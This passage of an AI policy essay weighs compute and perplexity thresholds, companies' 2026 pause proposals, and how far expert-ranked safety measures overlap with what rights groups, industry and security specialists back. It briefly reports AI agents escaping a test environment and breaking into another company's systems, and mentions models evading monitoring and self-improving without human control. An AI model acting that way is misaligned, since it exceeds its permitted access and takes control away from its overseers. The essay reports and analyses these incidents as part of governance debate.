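The higher figure would now miss some of the most capable models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A fixed threshold catches fewer dangerous models each year as training becomes more efficient. Lowering it would help for a time but would also bring in many harmless models.

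In a public consultation held alongside the Oxford survey, 14 of 45 participants had already warned that compute thresholds could quickly become outdated, and 26 thought they should only supplement other kinds of threshold. A register also seems most defensible as a supplement, because a government can use it to decide what to examine but not to determine whether a model is dangerous.

### What companies proposed in 2026

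In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

There is a serious argument against one company pausing alone. Suppose that the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. The frontier stops advancing for only about three months, until the rival catches up and takes the lead. If both companies pause, the delay lasts the full six months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that companies that decline to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. But the same argument would excuse every company from pausing first, and a promise to pause only if others do commits a company to very little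 until they agree.

Both leading companies had moved towards a joint slowdown by the summer. In June Anthropic called for the option to pause, and OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up.

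OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Later in September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, attributed the decision to the model falling short of company standards in alignment tests. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a model without a legal order, but weaker evidence that voluntary thresholds are enough, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and chose the response, and had a replacement ready within weeks.

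On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI wants shared rules because it expects cautious companies to fall behind without them. It said its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

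The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Outside verification and enforcement were among the qualities the Oxford panel valued most.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Suppose that a model reads three words and had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is

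(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4,

which means that it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. "Pretraining loss" is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale.

Perplexity has an advantage over computation as a measure, because it also falls when a company learns to train more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. A perplexity limit might cover efficient models that a compute register would miss.

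Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three objections to a limit based on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

1. Loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower ability score too (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
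2. A company could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker.
3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection is the strongest, because it rests on models that already exist. The second is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The Oxford panel expected this problem with thresholds in general (1.20). Kaplan does not reject limits, and would track loss along with a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several metrics would make a limit harder to game but give companies more to argue about when the metrics give conflicting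 results.

Anthropic wants legislation as well as agreements between companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists CEO Dario Amodei's five principles for that legislation, including testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people in control). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed training.

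### Bans, rights groups and security specialists

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Critics, including Reason in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), object to the bill's breadth. It has not become law, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

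The different camps come closest to agreeing on the narrower ban. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a dangerous ability, and a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed in 2024 that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval. But a ban, a speed limit and a requirement for human approval would affect a company whose models already write much of its code very differently.

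Rights and ethics researchers have often distrusted calls for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models responded that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the people AI was already harming. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability instead. Karpf (2026) raises a separate objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Oxford panel likewise rejected thresholds set by companies alone.

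Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who liked some of OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting but pointed to its executives' lobbying.

Security specialists mostly worry that a pause would help China. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the country to stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips, which fits poorly with a halt by American developers alone. But Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Pausing is therefore not a consensus measure, although the experts rated it above most measures on the 2023 list.

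### Measures that experts ranked low or never rated

The 2023 and 2024 surveys covered what developers should do to reduce large-scale risks. Several measures with strong support elsewhere fitted that frame badly.

| Measure | Treatment in the expert surveys | Judged weak or left out? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying affected people | M = 0.9 in 2023 | Lukewarm, with much uncertainty |
| Disclosing training data | Suggested by respondents in 2023 | Left out |
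| Labelling AI-made content | Absent from the 2023 and 2024 lists | Left out |
| Public consultation | Suggested in 2023 and 2024; public input scored 0.66 in the Oxford survey | Supported, but less than input from specialists |
| Export controls on chips | Absent from the 2023 and 2024 lists | Left out |

Notifying people whom a model will harm ranked near the bottom of the 2023 list, but only two of the 36 people who answered disagreed with it, while 14 were neutral or did not know. The wording may explain this, since a developer can rarely tell in advance whom a general-purpose model will hurt. The experts did not rate the more practical measure that rights groups usually ask for, which is that an employer, landlord or public agency tell people when it uses AI to make a decision about them.

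Disclosure of training data is a clearer omission. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a California law has a similar aim. Writers and artists want to know whether companies used their work, and rights groups want to look for bias and private information. Companies reply that the details are trade secrets. Disclosure could also help with extreme risk, because outsiders could check whether a developer had removed texts about making pathogens. No panel has estimated how much this would help.

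Labelling AI-made content has unusually wide support. In July 2023, companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other ways to identify such content. In January 2025, the US National Security Agency and allied agencies recommended attaching records of origin to images and video. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, supports such records if they do not expose the people who film abuses. The 2024 survey's list of 27 measures did not include labelling. Experts on extreme risk might well have ranked it low, because a label would not stop a pathogen or an AI system that had escaped human control, but the survey also covered harm to democracy, which labels could plausibly help reduce.

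Experts in the Oxford survey wanted input on thresholds from academics (1.43), civil society (1.28), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04) more than from the general public (0.66). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask citizens whether a test of a model is reliable, but it doesn't justify excluding them from deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values. OpenAI accepted this in principle in its 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, where it proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

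Both surveys omitted export controls because governments impose them, not developers. Security specialists have made them a priority since the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Companies disagree about them. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, counts the controls among the policies Anthropic has supported, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has campaigned against them. The controls could raise or lower extreme risk. If they lengthened the American lead from three months to nine, all American developers could pause for six months and still be ahead. But the controls could also make China less willing to join an agreement to slow down, and American companies might use the longer lead to build faster.

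## What the overlap can and cannot show

The eight priority measures in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, the 2024 survey, are a convenient short list to compare with what the other groups want. The table below places each group on the four levels of backing. It is one reading of the statements, pledges and bills described so far, and no group has checked its own column. A question mark means the placement is a judgement call.

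| Priority measure | Ethics and rights groups | AI industry | Security community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | Legal duty, mostly for bias and privacy | Voluntary | Voluntary (?) |
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | Legal duty, mostly for harm to individuals | Voluntary; Anthropic backs a legal duty | Some voluntary, some legal duty |
| Whistleblower protection | Legal duty (?) | Voluntary (?); Anthropic backs a legal duty | No position found |
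| Risk assessment before release | Legal duty | Voluntary | Voluntary (?) |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | No position found (?) | Voluntary | Voluntary (?) |
| Outside limits that trigger a halt | Split (?) | Voluntary, mostly with limits the company sets (?) | Split (?) |
| Filtering of requests and answers | No position found (?) | Voluntary | Voluntary (?) |
| Outside assessment of a company's own testing | No position found (?) | Voluntary | No position found (?) |

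Only audits, incident reporting and risk assessment have some backing in every column. The overlap on audits depends heavily on the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants outsiders to examine the most capable models. Without it, the audits in the rights groups' column would mainly cover bias and privacy, while those in the security column test for cyber and nuclear risks.

Some of the question marks reflect doubt about whether a group belongs in its column, such as the sponsors of California's whistleblower protections or the RAND researchers behind the security entry for risk committees. Others reflect doubt about whether a group backs the same measure, since security agencies' own tests are not quite independent audits. There is also doubt about how voluntary those tests still are after the events of June 2026.

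A more generous reader could count six measures instead of three. That reader would treat the AFL-CIO's shareholder campaign as support for risk committees, outside assessment of testing as a kind of audit, and the views of the few rights groups and former security officials who favour stopping dangerous models as support for outside limits.

### Could the match be chance?

Even a random choice of eight measures would include some that every group backs. The number depends on how many of the survey's 27 measures have such backing, and nobody has checked all 27.

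Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 12 of the 27 have backing from every group and that seven of the experts' eight are among them. A random choice of eight would on average include

8 × 12/27 ≈ 3.6

of the 12. There are 2,220,075 ways to choose eight measures from 27. In 11,880 of them, exactly seven come from the 12, and in another 495, all eight do. The chance of seven or more matches is therefore

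(11,880 + 495) / 2,220,075 ≈ 0.6%,

so luck would be a poor explanation.

If a looser coder accepted any friendly remark as backing and counted 22 of the 27 measures, a random choice would include about 6.5 of those 22 on average, and seven or more 53% of the time. The same seven matches would then be no evidence that experts and other groups favour the same measures. A coder who wants to find consensus can easily do so by loosening the definition of backing, but the overlap becomes less informative as the definition loosens.

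The table gives a weaker result than either example. If its three clear matches were the only broadly backed measures among all 27, a random choice of eight would include all three 2% of the time. But if two of the other 19 measures had equally broad backing, a random choice would produce three or more matches 14% of the time. If six others did, it would produce 2.7 matches on average. Bug bounties and access for vetted researchers plausibly have such backing, so the three matches are weak evidence that experts' priorities and broad support go together.

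These calculations also wrongly treat the measures as independent. A group that likes outside scrutiny will tend to support audits, outside assessment of testing and access for researchers, so one opinion can produce three matches. The survey's list also gives the same description for two measures, "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures", perhaps through a copying error. When measures are related like this, high counts happen by luck more often than the calculated 0.6%.

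### Agreement on a phrase

Short names are easy to agree with. Suppose that 90% of people support third-party audits but that three details are open: whether the law requires the audit, who chooses the auditor, and whether a bad result blocks the release. Suppose also that 70% of supporters favour the same answer to each question, and that their answers are unrelated. The most popular complete version then has the support of

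90% × 70% × 70% × 70% ≈ 31%.

Almost everyone supports audits, and more than two-thirds of people would still have some objection to the best-liked bill.

A similar pattern appears in the US federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied. Attacks on AI systems and flaws in their security came up in 332 of them, but only 73 of those (22%) described detailed measures. The share was below half for every risk. Anyone who counted mentions would greatly overestimate how much the documents would do about AI security.

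Schuett and colleagues reasonably defend broad agreement as a starting point. They describe a simple path from practice to law: companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators write the standards into law. Their survey was mainly meant to help best practices emerge, a stage where general ideas are useful. Legislators writing standards into law need answers to the questions the survey left open.

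Experts also still supported audits when given a more detailed description. The 2024 survey specified that auditors could be governments or independent bodies and would have enough technical access to test the model properly, and majorities still expected audits to reduce every type of risk. But those experts assumed competent regulators and good execution. *Effective Mitigations* also warns that experts who agreed a measure would reduce risk did not necessarily want governments to adopt it, since the survey did not ask them to weigh the costs. The surveys are a good reason to put audits on a legislature's agenda, but they provide little support for any particular clause of a bill.

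### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Groups may not need to settle their deeper disputes before they act. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that people focused on AI's near-term harms and people focused on its long-term dangers should cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements, an idea from constitutional law. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems when a deep disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

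They compare the idea with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with incompatible moral or religious doctrines accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. An incompletely theorized agreement can be more modest, because the parties need to agree only on a policy. A rights group might want incident reports to expose wrongful arrests, and a security agency might want them to learn about stolen models. Both could support the same reporting law without deciding which problem matters more.

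Stix and Maas also argue that divided communities lose influence. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology reduced the field's debate to a caricature. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences stayed united on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. These examples are suggestive, but they are few and differed in many other ways. For instance, the Cold War gave both superpowers their own reasons to sign a treaty.

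Most of the policy areas that Stix and Maas suggested in 2021 also differ from the measures at the top of the expert surveys. They proposed cooperation on norms for publishing AI research, military uses of AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from manipulation. What groups can agree on evidently depends on what they are worried about at the time.

The paper is frank about the drawbacks:

- The agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where it ends. Supporters of audits might split the first time an auditor rejects a model that the armed forces want.
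- It can come too early. Two groups that settle for one policy may stop a conversation that would have led both to prefer another.
- It can be so vague that it changes nothing. Everyone can endorse "responsible AI development" without resolving the dispute or doing anything differently, which Stix and Maas consider the worst outcome.

They recommend tying agreements to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. "Third-party audits" is more concrete than "responsible AI" but much less so than such a scheme.

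Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise doubts about this kind of cooperation, though not in direct reply to Stix and Maas. They warn that groups which share conferences and divide up the work can create "an appearance of unity without substantive integration". An organisation may also mention the other side's concerns as cover while changing nothing about its own work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems, but want it to preserve real disagreements rather than collapse them into "false consensus".

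Their data suggest that interest in public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, comes more from AI safety than from AI ethics. Among papers that seriously try to connect the two fields, 13 of the 38 from AI safety covered it, compared with one of the 21 from AI ethics. The numbers are small, and ethics researchers have written a great deal about auditing for bias. But an AI safety researcher who reads these papers could easily overestimate how much the other field has agreed to.

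*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that the conflict between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" is a false binary, and that neat distinctions between the two groups do not hold up when examined. If this is right, there may be less need for a truce than Stix and Maas supposed, and the columns in the table make each group look more united than it is.

An explicit agreement can avoid some of these problems. Asterisk's 2025 essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought together writers with opposed forecasts. One side expected AI to transform the world within about a decade, and the other expected gradual change like that brought by electricity. At a workshop that July, some of them had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. The writers agreed that a law or other rule should require frontier developers to disclose their safety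 measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during training as well as at the end, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection.

The essay is more specific than a survey item, and it records where its writers still disagree. One side thinks other controls can manage AI even if nobody solves alignment, while the other expects those controls to fail against superhuman systems, so readers can see where the agreement might fail. The essay does not specify who would pay the auditors or what would happen after a bad result. The writers also had unusually similar expectations for the next few years. Someone who came to expect superhuman AI within months might no longer think audits were enough.

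Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, start from shared aims instead of shared measures. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives alongside it, and if rival powers maintain enough stability to make that possible. Rights groups and security officials could both accept these aims. But the aims leave almost every question about audits or thresholds open, so they would have to be made much more specific to avoid the vagueness that Stix and Maas warned about.

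### Where the survey items came from

Some of the overlap between experts and companies results from how the measures were chosen. The 2023 statements came partly from labs' own practices and plans. The 2024 researchers looked for measures that experts had already recommended for similar risks, and for practices that some companies had adopted but others had not.

The 2024 paper lists the sources it drew on for each measure. It cites the 2023 survey for 15 of the 27 measures. Of the eight priority measures, it cites that survey for five, a 2023 UK government paper on frontier AI safety for six, and the companies' pledges to the White House for three. The pledges are one source for the audit measure and also one reason the table records industry support for it.

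The way the researchers narrowed their list probably increased the overlap further. They began with 37 measures and asked 15 people at an AI safety conference workshop to rate them. Labelling AI-generated content was among the five lowest-rated, and one participant commented that bad actors could use open-source alternatives. The researchers left it out of their final list of 27, so respondents to the main survey never rated it. Given its broad support elsewhere, labelling would have been a clear case of a popular measure that experts rated low.

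The way the eight priorities were chosen had a similar effect. A measure had to do well on all four types of risk, including bias and discrimination, which favoured measures that rights groups can use for their own purposes. Information security, which companies and security officials both want, was at a disadvantage because it does little to reduce bias.

None of this forced the experts to give high ratings, however. If they had simply endorsed what companies were doing, measures drawn from companies' own documents should have done well. Eight of the 27 cite a document published by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and none of those eight became a priority. If the experts had picked at random, this would have happened only about 3% of the time:

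(ways to choose 8 from the other 19) / (ways to choose 8 from 27) = 75,582 / 2,220,075 ≈ 3.4%.

Most of the eight are either restrictions on users or technical methods, such as training models to refuse harmful requests. The experts may have rated them lower for that reason, not because of where they came from. Still, this pattern would be unlikely if the panel were merely approving company practice. Bug bounties and information security also appeared in the White House pledges, and neither made the top eight.

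A match between the experts and the companies' 2023 pledges is weak evidence of independent agreement. The evidence is stronger when the match is with a group whose documents the researchers did not use.

### The same circles

When two surveys reach similar results, the second adds less evidence if people who ran the first also helped run it or answered it. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2024 surveys. Lennart Heim co-wrote the first and answered the second. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote the 2023 survey, reviewed the 2024 paper before publication.

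Some of the people surveyed have also done other research on these measures. Heim and Kevin Wei, who studied incident reporting systems together, both answered the 2024 survey, in which incident reporting did best. Atte Ojanen, who led the European panel study, answered it too. There is nothing improper about this in a small field, and the people who know most about a measure are the obvious ones to ask. But these experts read one another's papers and attend the same workshops, so the similar results of the three surveys are not independent findings.

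The respondents overlapped less than the authors did. Only Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Iason Gabriel appear on both public lists of respondents. The lists leave out about a third of the 2023 panel and a quarter of the 2024 panel, so more people could have been on both panels.

The 2024 panel was also much broader than the 2023 panel. About 14 of its 76 members specialised in discrimination and bias and 13 in democratic processes. It included two people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and one from AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated decisions. Six respondents worked in industry, far fewer than in 2023. Audits and risk assessments ranked near the top both times, even though the panels had very different members and answered different questions, so their high ranking is less likely to have depended on one set of respondents.

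Another reason to take agreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers seriously is that the two fields rarely work together. *Mind the Gap!* mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from 12 major conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Researchers in the two fields therefore have fewer chances to copy one another's conclusions.

But a small number of people connect the fields. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations that stayed within one field to 90.7%. If those few people sit on the panels, review the drafts and advise the campaign groups, a measure could appear to have support from both fields when most people in one of them have never considered it.

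### High rank and extra effort

Suppose that audits really are both effective and popular. A donor or campaigner could still do more good elsewhere, because popular measures may succeed without their help. The value of extra effort is roughly

risk reduction × change in the chance of adoption.

Imagine two measures that would cost the same to campaign for. A popular one would cut the risk by 10%, and a campaign would raise its chance of adoption from 80% to 85%. A contested one would cut the risk by only 6%, but a campaign would raise its chance from 10% to 25%. The expected reductions are

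popular measure: 10% × 5 percentage points = 0.5%

contested measure: 6% × 15 percentage points = 0.9%.

The campaign for the contested measure achieves almost twice as much, even though the popular measure is better and far more likely to happen. The result would change if a campaign could raise the popular measure's chance by more than 9 percentage points. Nobody knows these numbers for real measures, but the formula shows which ones matter. Expert scores for how good a measure is give a donor no information about how much a campaign would raise its chance, which is why the surveys of extra effort gave such different lists.

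CFG, a European think tank, has collected some of the missing information for Europe. It chose 20 policy options that it expects to work in five different futures for AI, and assessed how urgent, politically achievable and hard to carry out each one is. These ratings are closer to what a campaigner needs, although an easy policy may pass without a campaign.

Broad support does not guarantee that a measure will succeed. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, whose writers took part in the 2025 agreement, says common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs, but expects even the "easy" measures to be a huge challenge in practice. If governments cannot manage those, its writers see little hope for the more radical measures favoured by people who expect superintelligence soon. RAND's panel was also doubtful about US federal action.

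A popular measure can also pass in a weak form, as bias audits did in New York City and incident reporting did in California. The formula can take account of this. Suppose that some kind of audit law is certain to pass, and that a weak version would cut the risk by 2% and a strong one by 10%. If a campaign raises the chance of the strong version from 20% to 40%, it achieves

(10% − 2%) × 20 percentage points = 1.6%,

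which is more than either of the other campaigns. The useful work on a popular measure may therefore be in the details: how much access auditors get, who pays them, and what happens when a model fails. Those are also the details on which the groups disagree most, so a campaign for the strong version could lose some of the allies that made the measure popular.
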